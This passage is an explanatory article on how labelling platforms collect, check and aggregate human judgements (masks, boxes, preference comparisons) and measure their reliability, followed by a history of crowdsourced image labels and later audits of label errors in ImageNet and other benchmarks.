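# Human feedback data for computer vision and language models: how labelling platforms collect it, check it and use it to evaluate models

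## What a labelling platform does and how label reliability is measured

Data labelling means attaching human judgements to data so that a machine-learning model can learn from them or its developers can check what it has learned. For example, a labeller might trace the outline of a car in a street photograph, or read two chatbot answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers of image-recognition systems have bought outlines and category names in bulk since the late 2000s. Chatbot developers now buy comparisons in much the same way, often through the same software.

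A labelling platform is software that shows each item to the people who label it (annotators), stores their answers, checks some of them and exports the results as a file. The requester is the organisation that orders the labels and writes or approves the instructions. Some requesters run the platform with their own staff. Others recruit crowdworkers, who take small paid tasks online, or outsource the work to a managed vendor, a company that recruits, trains and supervises annotators and delivers finished labels. Label Studio (from HumanSignal), CVAT and Encord are three platforms in current use, and their manuals are detailed enough to follow a task from start to finish.

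In one labelling task, an annotator marks every pixel of a photograph that belongs to a car, producing a mask. In another, called a preference comparison, the annotator judges which of two model outputs is better. A reviewer can check the mask against the car in the photograph, but there is no similar reference for deciding which of two decent answers is better, and this causes much of the difficulty with comparisons.

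### From instructions to delivery

The requester first writes instructions. For the car, these specify whether to include the wing mirrors and the driver behind the windscreen, and what to do where a lamp post splits the view of the body in two. For the comparison, they specify how to weigh accuracy against tone or length. According to HumanSignal's *Project settings*, a requester can make the instructions pop up before work starts in Label Studio. Otherwise, annotators see them only if they click a button.

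The design of the labelling screen also affects the answers annotators give. Label Studio's *Side-by-Side LLM Output Comparison* template needs only a prompt and two answers, and the annotator clicks the better answer. Its sample prompt asks for the capital of France and offers Paris and London, but real pairs are closer in quality. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes finer scales, with either five points and a tie in the middle or eight points and no tie, which makes the annotator favour one answer.

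Next, annotators must qualify. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, the researchers used Prolific, a site for paid studies, to recruit native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree. They admitted only those who got at least 9 of 10 easy comparisons right. Someone choosing at random between two answers would pass about once in a hundred tries (11 of the 1,024 possible answer patterns pass), so the test screens out people who don't read the answers, but it doesn't test how well people judge when both answers are good.

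The platform then hands out the items. The number of annotators who label the same item is called the overlap. In Label Studio it is one unless the requester raises it, either for all the items or for a share of them. With an overlap of one, there is no agreement to measure. More overlap costs more money, and the agreement is informative only if the annotators work independently. By default, annotators in Encord's *Consensus Workflows* do not see each other's labels, but an optional setting shows the first annotator's finished labels to all later annotators. Encord offers this setting as an aid to consistency, but it is likely to make the labels more consistent even when the first annotator is wrong.

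Platforms test annotators with gold items, which are tasks with a known answer mixed into the ordinary work. HumanSignal's *Ground truth annotations* explains that Label Studio compares both annotators' work and model predictions with a verified answer and gives each a score between 0 and 1. The requester can put gold items at the start as an entrance test, spread them through the project, or both, and the software can pause anyone whose score falls below a threshold. CVAT offers either a separate set of gold answers for a sample of the images or "honeypots", gold images that it mixes at random into each annotator's batch. CVAT's *Automated QA, Review & Honeypots* recommends preparing gold answers for 5 to 15% of the images and choosing those images at random. A hundred frames are enough for a set of 2,000, but a set of 30 needs eight to ten. Random selection matters because every annotator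 would pass if the gold images were the easy ones.

A gold item for a comparison task needs a pair on which nobody could reasonably disagree, which makes it easy almost by definition. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) included pairs of identical responses in a task where annotators rated how similar two responses were. Of 48 judgements on these pairs, 46 gave the top score of 5 and none was below 4. This is good evidence that the annotators were paying attention, but it shows little about how they rated responses that were only partly similar.

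In review, a second person checks or corrects a finished label before delivery. A Label Studio requester can send reviewers a fixed percentage of items, or a larger share of the items on which annotators disagreed and a smaller share of the rest. A reviewer who rejects a label can return it to the annotator, pass the task to somebody else or leave it rejected, which is the default for new projects. Encord has a setting that hides annotators' names from the reviewer. Label Studio can score annotators by how often reviewers accept their work. This saves the expense of gold items, but it measures annotators against the reviewer's opinion.

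When several people label the same item, aggregation combines their answers into a single label. AWS calls this step *annotation consolidation* in a labelling service that is now closed to new customers. For a comparison, the simplest rule is a majority vote among an odd number of people. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If all three make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 80%. More complex rules use statistical models of annotator error to give some people's votes more weight.

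Before a vote on masks, the software has to work out which outlines belong to the same object. In CVAT's *Consensus-based annotation*, the software matches shapes that overlap enough, merges them and scores each merged object from 0 to 1. With five annotators, a score of 0.8 means that about four of them agreed on the object. A reviewer can then start with the low-scoring objects. Encord leaves the choice to a person. In one of its sample workflows, four annotators label each item, and the reviewer has to find three whose labels are correct and agree. Items that fail are archived and can't be reopened, so the dataset is cleaner partly because hard items have been removed.

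Finally, the platform exports a file that records the car as a set of pixels with a category name, and the comparison as a prompt with a chosen answer and a rejected one. Encord's export from these consensus projects includes only the labels that reviewers marked as best, so a buyer who wants to know how much annotators disagreed about a label also needs their individual answers.

### Training and evaluation

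A developer can use that file to evaluate models or to train them. Labelbox's *LLM human preference editor*, a comparison tool from another platform, supports both uses. For evaluation, people compare the outputs of several model configurations, and the developer picks a configuration. For training, the developer uses the comparisons to train a reward model, which learns to score new outputs, and then trains a chatbot to produce answers that score well. This training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

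Annotators can see the same screen whether they are comparing outputs for training or for evaluation, but the pairs differ. An evaluation usually compares outputs from different models. For training, Labelbox describes comparing several outputs from a single model. Lambert explains that developers generally want on-policy data, meaning judgements of outputs from the model being trained or a close relative, because each family of models has its own patterns of writing. Human-made masks also serve both purposes. Developers use some to train a model to find cars, for example, and hold out others to compare with the model's masks on images it wasn't trained on.

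Label errors do more harm in evaluation than in training. A model can learn a fair amount from thousands of slightly wrong labels if the errors aren't systematic. In a test set, every wrong label causes a correct answer to be marked wrong or an incorrect one to be marked right, so a perfect model tested on labels that are 5% wrong scores 95%. CVAT therefore recommends repeated labelling especially for the gold set. If gold items make up 3% of the images and three to five people label each, the extra work costs roughly 10 to 15% as much as labelling the whole dataset once.

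Even a carefully built test set of comparisons retains a lot of disagreement. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from experienced AI safety researchers' preferences between research proposals, and looked for cases on which people agree. Human researchers are still estimated to agree with the labels on its 92 pairs only 77% of the time. A model that scored 90% would therefore match the labels more often than a researcher does, and it is not obvious how to interpret such a score.

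### Agreement between annotators

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same answer. When annotators choose between two chatbot responses, only exact matches count as agreement. For more than two annotators, HumanSignal's *Task agreement and how it is calculated* describes a version that averages the result over every pair.

Agreement can also be measured as "consensus", the share of people who chose the most popular answer, which can give much higher numbers than pairwise agreement. HumanSignal's *Consensus Agreement for GenAI Evaluation* gives an example in which two of three people prefer the same chatbot answer. Consensus agreement is 66%, but pairwise agreement is 33%, because only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees. HumanSignal recommends the consensus figure for identifying which answer people like, and it's fine for that purpose, but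 it overstates reliability. When three people choose between two answers, at least two must choose the same one, so the lowest possible score is 66%, and three people flipping coins would average 75%.

Coin flips are a problem for percent agreement generally, since people who guess will sometimes guess alike. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, gives the formula:

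kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals chance, and negative when it is worse than chance.

Suppose two annotators label 100 items using two labels, and agree on 80 of them. How good that agreement is depends on how often they use each label. Each annotator might use both labels equally often, or each might label 90 of the 100 items "acceptable".

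| | Labels used equally often | "Acceptable" used 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "acceptable" | 40 | 80 |
| Both say "unacceptable" | 40 | 0 |
| They differ | 20 | 20 |
| Agreement by chance (Pe) | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 |
| Kappa | (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.6 | (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18 = −0.11 |

In the right-hand column, each annotator marked ten items as unacceptable, but they had none in common. If the requester ordered the labels to find the bad items, the labels are unusable even though the annotators agreed on 80% of the items.

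Real projects produce the same pattern. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when a chatbot should act on what it remembers about a user, had two annotators check revised test material. They agreed in 99.25% of 400 judgements on whether a remembered preference applied to a situation, with a kappa of 0.985. On another check, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199, which gives 99.5% agreement but a kappa of exactly 0. Neither annotator did anything wrong, but one rejection is too few to tell whether they would recognise the same bad pairs.

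Kappa measures agreement between two annotators, while Krippendorff's alpha works for any number, even if some annotators don't label every item. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. James also describes Gwet's AC1 and AC2, which are more stable when one label dominates.

All of these measures depend on what counts as a disagreement. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of chatbot answers and could call a tie. The researchers left out one person, who agreed with the other five less than they agreed with each other. Those five reached an alpha of 0.47, which looks mediocre, but in 63% of their disagreements one person had called a tie and the other had picked a side. Where two people both picked a side, kappa averaged 0.68. So they seldom preferred opposite answers, and mostly disagreed about how large a difference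 justified picking a side.

Label Studio's *How to judge the quality of a vendor's preference data*, a guide for buyers, sets the minimum acceptable agreement score at about 0.6 and treats anything lower as a sign that annotators understood the task differently. James is more cautious, noting that researchers do not universally accept any such threshold and that a coefficient should come with a confidence interval. On the 100 items of the worked example, a kappa of 0.6 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.76, so a buyer who drops one vendor at 0.55 and hires another at 0.65 on samples of that size is mostly responding to chance.

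### Overlap scores for masks

Two people almost never mark exactly the same pixels, so exact matching doesn't work for masks, and the usual measures compare areas instead. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that both annotators marked divided by the area that at least one of them marked. Dice is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two masks' areas. Either can be computed from the other (Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)), and they rank pairs of masks in the same order. Dice is higher except at 0 and 1, where the two are equal. An "overlap" of 0.9 is therefore ambiguous unless the measure is named, because a Dice of 0.9 is an IoU of only 0.82.

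Both measures penalise the same error more heavily on small objects than on large ones. If two identical square masks are 10 pixels wide and one is shifted sideways by a pixel, the IoU is 90/110, or 0.82. If they are 100 pixels wide, it is 0.98. For a distant pole two pixels wide, the same shift gives 0.33. CVAT lets requesters set a threshold that rises with the size of the object, and offers another measure, Boundary F, for cases where the edge matters. The requester picks a tolerance in pixels, and the software calculates what share of each outline lies within that distance of the other, then combines the two shares. Missing a hole in the middle of a large object barely changes the IoU, but it lowers Boundary F.

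When a picture contains many objects, CVAT first decides which shapes match and then scores the matches. If the gold answer has 10 cars and the annotator marks 8 of them correctly and nothing else, recall (the share of gold objects found) is 80%, and Dice, calculated here over objects instead of pixels, is 88.9%. An overall score can hide poor results in a rare category, much as percent agreement does. In another CVAT example, with 90 cars and 10 pedestrians, an annotator finds every car and half the pedestrians. Recall is 95% when the categories are pooled, 75% when the two categories are averaged, and 50% for the worst category, pedestrians. CVAT reports the pooled figure by default, which seems a poor choice for self-driving car data.

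### Whether annotators agree with themselves

Test-retest consistency is how often an annotator gives the same answer when shown the same item again later. Annotators may disagree with each other because they want different things or because they have no settled view, and test-retest consistency separates these two cases.

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal facts about them and one without. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 73.9% when they had first chosen "much better" and 58.6% when they had first chosen "slightly better". The sample was small, and because the scale included "about the same", some of the changed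 judgements may have been moves to a tie rather than reversals. Still, the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences, and participants were judging answers to their own questions, so few settings seem more likely to produce consistent judgements. The researchers dropped the slight preferences before training and testing their model.

A low figure like this also limits how accurately any program can predict the labels. Suppose a person has a favourite in every pair and picks it 80% of the time. Her choices in two separate sittings then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A program that always predicted her favourite would still match only 80% of her recorded choices.

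### From comparisons to scores

Annotators judge pairs, but a developer usually wants one number for each answer or each model. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives every competitor a score s and assumes that only the difference between two scores matters:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. For a win rate p, the score gap is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). A 75% win rate is odds of 3 to 1, so the gap is the logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Gaps add up, so if A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A's score is about 2.2 above C's. The model then predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. A ranking can therefore cover many models when annotators have seen only some of the pairs.

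In an evaluation, each chatbot gets one score. In training, the reward model scores each answer to each prompt, and the developer adjusts the model until the answers people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. Most finer distinctions are lost. Lambert notes that developers reduce even judgements made on an eight-point scale to a choice between two answers when they train the reward model.

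The formula can't represent ties, or a circle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Careless judgements also shrink the gaps between scores, making models look more alike than they are. If attentive annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time, the gap between the two scores is 2.2. If a fifth of the judgements are instead random, A's win rate falls to 82% and the gap to 1.5.

### Why agreement does not make a label right

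Reliable labels can still lack validity, which means they do not measure what the requester wanted to measure. Suppose two annotators always choose the longer answer without reading either one. They agree on every pair, so their kappa is 1, and they make the same choices a week later. They also pass a gold test if the better answers in it happen to be the longer ones. Bradley-Terry can turn their choices into scores, but those scores reflect length rather than quality.

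Label Studio warns buyers that annotators who favour length, a confident tone or neat formatting will agree with one another without judging quality. James adds that agreement of this kind can also come from oversimplified or biased guidelines, and from tight deadlines, which push people towards quick, superficial judgements. Segmentation masks can have the same problem. If the instructions don't mention shadows and every annotator includes the dark patch under a car, the IoU between their masks will be excellent, but the masks will cover more than the car.

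Several common platform settings raise agreement without making labels more valid. Label Studio can add annotators to a contested item one at a time until agreement reaches a threshold. Because it stops at that point, final scores are higher than they would be with a fixed number of annotators per item. Archiving items without consensus also raises agreement, by removing them from the score. Excluding an annotator who disagrees with the rest, as in the study of diffusion models as judges, has the same effect. That annotator may have been careless or may have been the only one to check the facts, and agreement figures alone can't show which. Sending reviewers mainly to items with low agreement is a sensible way to save time, but it misses errors that all the annotators share.

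Evidence of validity has to come from outside the annotators' answers. James recommends comparing labels with external references and looking closely at ambiguous cases. An expert can check the outline of a car at high magnification, and someone can check a date in a chatbot's answer or run its code. Such checks are especially important for comparisons because, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only better than the alternative on the screen. Both answers may be wrong, and the comparison is still valid if every annotator prefers the more polite one.

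Low agreement does not show that labels are bad, either. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of research from 2020 to 2025, calls it a fallacy to treat human disagreement as technical noise. That goes too far for the mask, since an annotator who left out half the bonnet has made a mistake. But it seems right for two competent answers that differ mainly in tone, where a majority vote records which taste was more common among the people who happened to be working that day.

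## Crowdsourced image labels and repeated votes, 2006 to 2014

By the mid-2000s, computer vision researchers needed more labelled photographs than they and their students could produce. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that opened in 2005, let them pay anyone a few cents to do a small task. The survey *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (Kovashka, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2016) describes such sites as an inexpensive way to capture human knowledge for a vast number of visual tasks. Researchers could not supervise the workers, but at that price they could ask several of them the same question and compare the answers.

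### ImageNet: confirming what a search engine found

ImageNet showed that crowdsourced labelling could work on a large scale. Its categories came from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into concepts, and the goal was to collect 500 to 1,000 photographs for most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun concepts. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) reported in *ImageNet* on the first 3.2 million images, in 5,247 categories. An earlier source of labels was an online game in which two players tried to type the same word for a picture. Its labels could be too general, because players in a hurry typed "bird" rather than "sparrow", or ambiguous, because "bank" could mean a river bank or a financial institution.

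Nobody can pick the right label from thousands of categories for every photograph, so the ImageNet team searched online for each category and asked people only whether each image matched it. About 10% of search results at the time were correct, so the team collected more than 10,000 candidate images per category. They added words from the broader category to the query ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The project's poster, ImageNet (2009), lists Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr as sources.

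On Mechanical Turk, workers saw a set of candidate images with a definition and a Wikipedia link, and selected the images that contained the object. The instructions told them to ignore clutter, partly hidden objects and the number of objects. An image entered the dataset if enough workers selected it, and "enough" depended on the category. For each category, at least ten people first voted on a random sample of images. From these votes the team estimated how likely an image was to be good after any combination of yes and no votes:

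| Votes so far | Cat | Burmese cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 85% | 69% |
| 2 yes | 97% | 83% |
| 3 yes | 99% | 90% |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 85% | 68% |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 46% | 49% |

Workers then voted on each remaining image until its probability passed a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 95%, two yes votes would be enough for a cat, but three would not be enough for a Burmese cat. This method sensibly spends more money where people disagree. But Deng and colleagues describe no way to check which sample images were "good" apart from the votes. If most of the first ten people can't tell a Burmese cat from another dark cat, the table will overstate how reliable their votes are.

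To measure accuracy, the team had a separate group of people check images from 80 randomly chosen categories at each level of the hierarchy. These checkers accepted 99.7% of the labels on average, though the poster gives a figure of over 97%. Later audits of ImageNet's best-known test images found far more errors.

### Drawing a box and checking it

These labels named an object without giving its position. To train a program that finds objects, developers also need a tight box around each one. Checking boxes by vote is expensive because several people must draw each box, and drawing one takes much longer than answering yes or no. In *Crowdsourcing Annotations for Visual Object Detection*, Su, Deng and Li (2012) therefore had one person draw each box and others check it.

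If the photograph shows several raccoons, one worker draws a box around a raccoon that doesn't have one yet. A second worker checks that the box is tight and includes every visible part of the animal. If the box fails, the system requests a new drawing. A third worker checks whether every raccoon has a box, and if not, the image goes back for another drawing. Workers had to pass a test before starting any of these tasks, and in the drawing test they learned immediately what was wrong with a poor box.

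The researchers also tested the workers who checked the boxes by mixing gold items into their work. For good boxes, they used ones that at least three workers had approved and none had rejected, and they made bad boxes by shifting good ones. A gold set needs both kinds, since a worker who approves everything would pass a test made only of good boxes. The system accepted 89.9% of submissions for the quality check and 95.0% for the coverage check. Most of the rejected submissions came from workers who had given every item the same answer.

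The researchers tried the system on 2,000 images from ten categories and inspected the results themselves. They judged 99.2% of the boxes accurate, and 97.9% of the images had a box on every object. To reach this quality, the workflow discarded more than a third of the boxes drawn, as only 4,267 of 6,861 (62.2%) passed the quality check. Training the workers raised the pass rate only modestly, from 58.0% to 62.2%.

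Drawing a box took 50.8 seconds on average, the quality check 21.9 and the coverage check 15.3, for a total of 88.0 seconds. Having two people draw the same box and comparing the results would take at least 116.9 seconds, including the coverage check, or about a third longer. Neither total includes redrawing. Since 62.2% of boxes passed, each good box takes 1.6 drawings on average. If two drawings match only when both are good, redrawing would raise the totals to about 132 and 179 seconds, and the second method would still take about a third longer. Su and colleagues had used the workflow on more than a million ImageNet images by the time they published.

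### COCO: a different rule for each stage

Outlining an object takes longer than drawing a box around it. To build the COCO dataset, Lin, Maire and colleagues (*Microsoft COCO*, 2014) collected 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes and had Mechanical Turk workers outline 2.5 million objects in them, splitting the work into three stages.

First, workers marked which of 91 categories appeared in an image. To avoid asking 91 questions per image, the screen showed 11 broader groups, such as animals, and workers skipped any group that was absent. Eight people labelled each image, and a category counted as present if any one of them had marked it, whereas ImageNet required a majority. Workers at later stages could remove a category marked by mistake, but an object that nobody had marked would probably stay missing. If each person has a 50% chance of noticing a small object, all eight miss it only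 0.4% of the time (0.5⁸). The rule also increases false alarms. If each person wrongly marks an absent category 1% of the time, at least one of the eight will do so 7.7% of the time.

In the second stage, eight workers per image marked each object of a given category with a cross, up to ten per worker. This stage took about 10,000 hours of work, compared with about 20,000 for the first.

In the third stage, a single worker traced each object. Tracing took 22 hours per 1,000 masks, or about 80 seconds each, which comes to 55,000 hours for all 2.5 million. The team reported over 70,000 hours for the whole project, but the figures for the separate stages add up to about 85,000. Before tracing objects in a category, workers had to trace a practice object from it until their outline matched a reference closely enough, and about one in three passed.

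Other workers then looked through grids of 64 masks and picked out the poor ones. Each grid contained four masks known to be bad, and a worker had to catch at least three of them. Three people saw each mask, and if any of them objected, two more people reviewed it. If a disputed mask received fewer than four approvals out of five, the object went back to be traced again.

To measure the accuracy of the first stage, seven of the researchers acted as experts and labelled some of the same images as the crowdworkers, and their majority vote served as the reference. Eight crowdworkers together found more of the categories than any single expert did. The experts often disagreed with each other, sometimes because an image was ambiguous and sometimes over what a category included. COCO's labels are more reliable partly because the team left 11 categories that were hard to label reliably out of the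 first release. These included mirrors and street signs, which were ambiguous, and desks, which people confused with dining tables.

### When a majority vote works

In the earlier example, a majority vote among three independent annotators raised accuracy from 80% to 89.6%. Accuracy reaches 94.2% with five annotators and 96.7% with seven, so each extra pair costs the same but improves accuracy less than the previous pair.

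Majority voting only helps if annotators are right more often than not. If three annotators are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time, a small gain for triple the cost. If each is right only 40% of the time, as could easily happen with two similar breeds of dog, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than a single annotator.

The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose that one image in ten is so misleading that everyone gets it wrong, and that annotators are right 88.9% of the time on the rest, so each still averages 80%. A majority of three is now right 86.9% of the time, and adding more annotators can't raise that above 90%. A requester can't tell the misleading images from the easy ones by the votes alone, because the vote on the misleading images will be unanimous.

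Errors like this are common. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) describes a project in which annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same difficult ones. For images, the usual causes are probably a lack of expertise and a badly worded question, both of which affect everyone who answers.

### Weighting annotators by their accuracy

A plain vote also counts careful and careless annotators equally. If the requester knows how accurate each one is, a weighted vote does better. For two equally common labels and independent errors, the best weight for an annotator with accuracy p is the log-odds:

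weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose one annotator with 95% accuracy labels an image "wolf" and two with 60% accuracy label it "husky". The first annotator's vote has a weight of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The other two votes each have a weight of ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41, for a total of 0.81. The difference is 2.13 in favour of "wolf", and converting this from log-odds gives an 89% probability that the image shows a wolf. A majority vote would have chosen "husky". It would take eight independent annotators with 60% accuracy to outweigh the first.

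Requesters rarely know these accuracies, because measuring them requires images with known answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addressed the same problem in medicine, where several doctors record a patient's history and nobody has the true answers. Its method estimates the true answers and the doctors' error rates together.

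The model has two sets of unknown numbers. One is how common each label is, π(k). The other is a table of error rates for each annotator, where θj(k, y) is the probability that annotator j answers y when the true label is k. Given these, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible true label:

P(true label is k) ∝ π(k) × θ1(k, y1) × θ2(k, y2) × θ3(k, y3) × …

To find the unknown numbers, Dawid and Skene used the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two calculations:

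1. Start with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote.
2. M-step: treat the current guess as correct and estimate how common each label is and how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake.
3. E-step: use those estimates in the formula above to work out new probabilities for the true labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The wolf example shows how this can overturn a majority without any known answers. A is the good annotator, and B and C are the weaker ones. Over 100 images with two equally common labels, all three would typically agree on 35. A would be alone against the other two on 17, B on 24 and C on 24. Judged by the majority vote, A is right 83% of the time and B and C 76%. From these figures, the algorithm estimates that A's lone dissents have a 33% chance of being right. But B and C disagree with each other almost as often as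 they would by chance, while each agrees with A more often, and this gradually shifts the estimates in A's favour. In the fifth round, the estimated chance that A's lone dissents are right passes 50%. Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure", and here the estimates take dozens more rounds to settle at the true values, 95% for A and 60% for B and C.

The example also shows the risk of using a small dataset. The estimates depend on B and C agreeing on 52 of 100 images, when two people labelling by coin flip would agree on about 50. A real project would need thousands of images to distinguish a difference that small from chance.

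Because the model has a full table of error rates for each annotator, it can correct for bias as well as carelessness. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two annotators choose label 1 and a third chooses label 2. Only 20% of items are truly label 1, and when the true label is 2, the first two annotators wrongly choose label 1 40% and 30% of the time. The third rarely misses label 1 when it is correct. The probability of label 1 is therefore only 11%, and it would be only 34% even if both labels were equally common. An annotator who gives the same mix of answers whatever the image shows has no influence on the result. One who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, provided that most of the others are honest.

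The model still assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent once the true label is fixed. If B and C make the same mistakes because neither knows what a wolf looks like, their agreement will raise their estimated accuracy and lower A's, and the weighting will make the results worse.

### What later audits found

Most research with ImageNet used a subset of 1,000 categories prepared for an annual competition, and researchers usually tested their models on its 50,000 validation images. Several teams have since relabelled some or all of those images.

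*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) examined the question that ImageNet's workers were asked. They saw one proposed label and didn't know what the other categories were. Most people shown a terrier and asked whether the picture contains a Norfolk terrier will say yes, although ImageNet has 24 terrier breeds. The researchers asked workers the same kind of question about several plausible labels for each of 10,000 validation images. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted another label at least as often as the official one. When new workers saw the plausible labels side by side and had to pick one for the main object, their answers covered far fewer labels. The task's design therefore caused some of the confusion, and more votes on the original question would not have removed it.

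This may also explain the 99.7% accuracy reported in 2009. The checkers verified finished labels, and if they too saw one label at a time, they would have accepted many of the same mistakes. The samples also differed, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

Of the 10,000 images, 2,156 contained objects from two or more categories. In 650 of these, most workers chose something other than the official label as the main object. Programs trained on ImageNet still predicted the official label for such images much more often than a random choice among the objects would. Tsipras and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned quirks of how the dataset was made.

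Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the full validation set in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, using image models to propose labels. The team kept the official label where all the models agreed with it. For each of the remaining 24,889 images, five people judged the proposed labels, up to eight at a time, and the team combined their answers with the Dawid-Skene model. A majority vote did "well but worse" than that model when checked against labels from computer vision experts. Of the labels the vote kept, 90.8% were correct, but it found only 71.8% of the correct ones. For animals, the team added the official label as a sixth vote, because it drew indirectly on expert websites and the five people were not experts.

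The official labels used to grade models matched the new ones, which recorded people's considered answers, on 90.02% of the images that received a new label. By 2020, two published models matched the new labels slightly more often, at 90.55% and 90.54%.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller looked for label errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio (*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, 2021). They used a model's predictions to flag doubtful labels, then asked five workers on Mechanical Turk whether each flagged item showed the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers chose it. By this definition, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick drawings.

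For ImageNet, the figure was 2,916 labels, or about 6%. In about half of these cases (1,428), a majority agreed on a different label. In 597, most people saw both objects, so the official label was incomplete rather than false. In 293, most chose neither label, and in 598 there was no majority. The total excludes any errors in images that the model had not flagged, because nobody checked those.

Correcting the errors did not change the ranking of the models tested, but larger models reproduced the original labelling errors more often than smaller ones. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by 6 percentage points, ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. This result matters most for companies whose test data are noisier than ImageNet.

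*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) is the newest and most laborious full audit. The team recruited and trained seven annotators, who studied groups of related categories before labelling anything. They found that about 12% of the official labels were wrong. In roughly 8% of images the official label didn't match any valid one, and another 3.8% contained nothing from the 1,000 categories. A third of all images contained objects from several categories, compared with 14.9% in the labels from Beyer's team.

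Much of that last difference comes from the instructions. At first, annotators had to label every object they could find, so the results depended on how hard each person looked. The team then limited the task to objects that stand out at first sight. They had expected to write reliable guidelines in advance, but had to keep revising them as annotators came across new cases. The team also cites research on bird photographs in which one expert's label was better than the average of ten crowdworkers' labels.

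The new labels also have weaknesses. The annotators were not wildlife experts, and they could see models' suggestions, which may have influenced them. But the suggestions were also useful. In an earlier check of difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with the trained annotators, the annotators accepted or incorporated GPT-4o's answer about half the time.

On images with at least one valid label, the new labels raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.6%. The accuracy of EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet's own labels, hardly changed, going from 91.33% to 91.38%. Some of GPT-5.4's gain comes from more lenient scoring, since any valid label now counts as correct, but both models were scored this way and the gap between them still shrank from 19 percentage points to 14. The official labels had favoured models trained on data with the same quirks.

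Label errors become more concentrated when researchers build harder tests by keeping the images that models get wrong, so a model's answer may well be right when such a test marks it wrong. If 6% of labels are wrong and a model fails on all of those images and on a tenth of the rest, 39% of its failures are label errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports figures very close to this for 5,646 images in the ImageNet-Hard test set, which it traced back to the original validation set. The people who relabelled these images in 2020 had accepted none of the proposed categories for 39% of them, compared with 6% for the validation set as a whole.

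With boxes, by contrast, most errors are omissions. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes a re-annotation of four detection datasets, including Pascal VOC, an older dataset with a reputation for quality. Removing bad boxes and adding missing ones left Pascal VOC with 8.0% more labelled objects in its training images and 9.2% more in its validation images. Under the original labels, a model that correctly found one of the missing objects would have lost marks.

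## Image models that propose labels for people to check, 2015 to 2026

Several of the ImageNet audits used models to suggest labels, which annotators then judged. Such a suggestion is called a pre-label, and a person can accept, reject or correct it. By 2015 researchers were also using pre-labels to build datasets, because checking a label is usually faster than making one, as Su and colleagues' timings for boxes showed. ImageNet's workers had also only confirmed labels, but those labels came from a search engine. An image model can also propose a position or an outline, and developers can retrain it on people's answers to improve its next proposals.

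### A classifier that labels the easy images

In *LSUN*, Yu, Seff and colleagues (2015) aimed to collect about a million images per category, compared with about a thousand in ImageNet. Google's image search gave them up to 100 million candidates for each category. In each round, Mechanical Turk workers labelled a random sample of 40,000 candidates. The researchers trained a classifier on most of these and held back 10,000 to set two thresholds for its scores. They set the upper threshold so that 95% of the images above it belonged to the category, and the lower one so that only 1% of the category's images fell below it. The classifier accepted images above the upper threshold and rejected those below the lower one. The images in between went into the next round, until few enough remained for people to label them all.

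On average, one human label was enough to label about 40 images. Trained experts checked a sample from 11 categories and judged about 90% of the labels correct, which is lower than the 95% threshold suggests. Most of the errors involved toys, computer-rendered pictures and photo collages. These images confused the workers as well as the classifier, so the images used to set the thresholds contained the same mistakes, and the method spread them to images that no one had checked.

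Adding LSUN images to an existing training set cut a classifier's error on ten kinds of scene from 28.6% to 22.2%.

### Checking boxes, or drawing them faster

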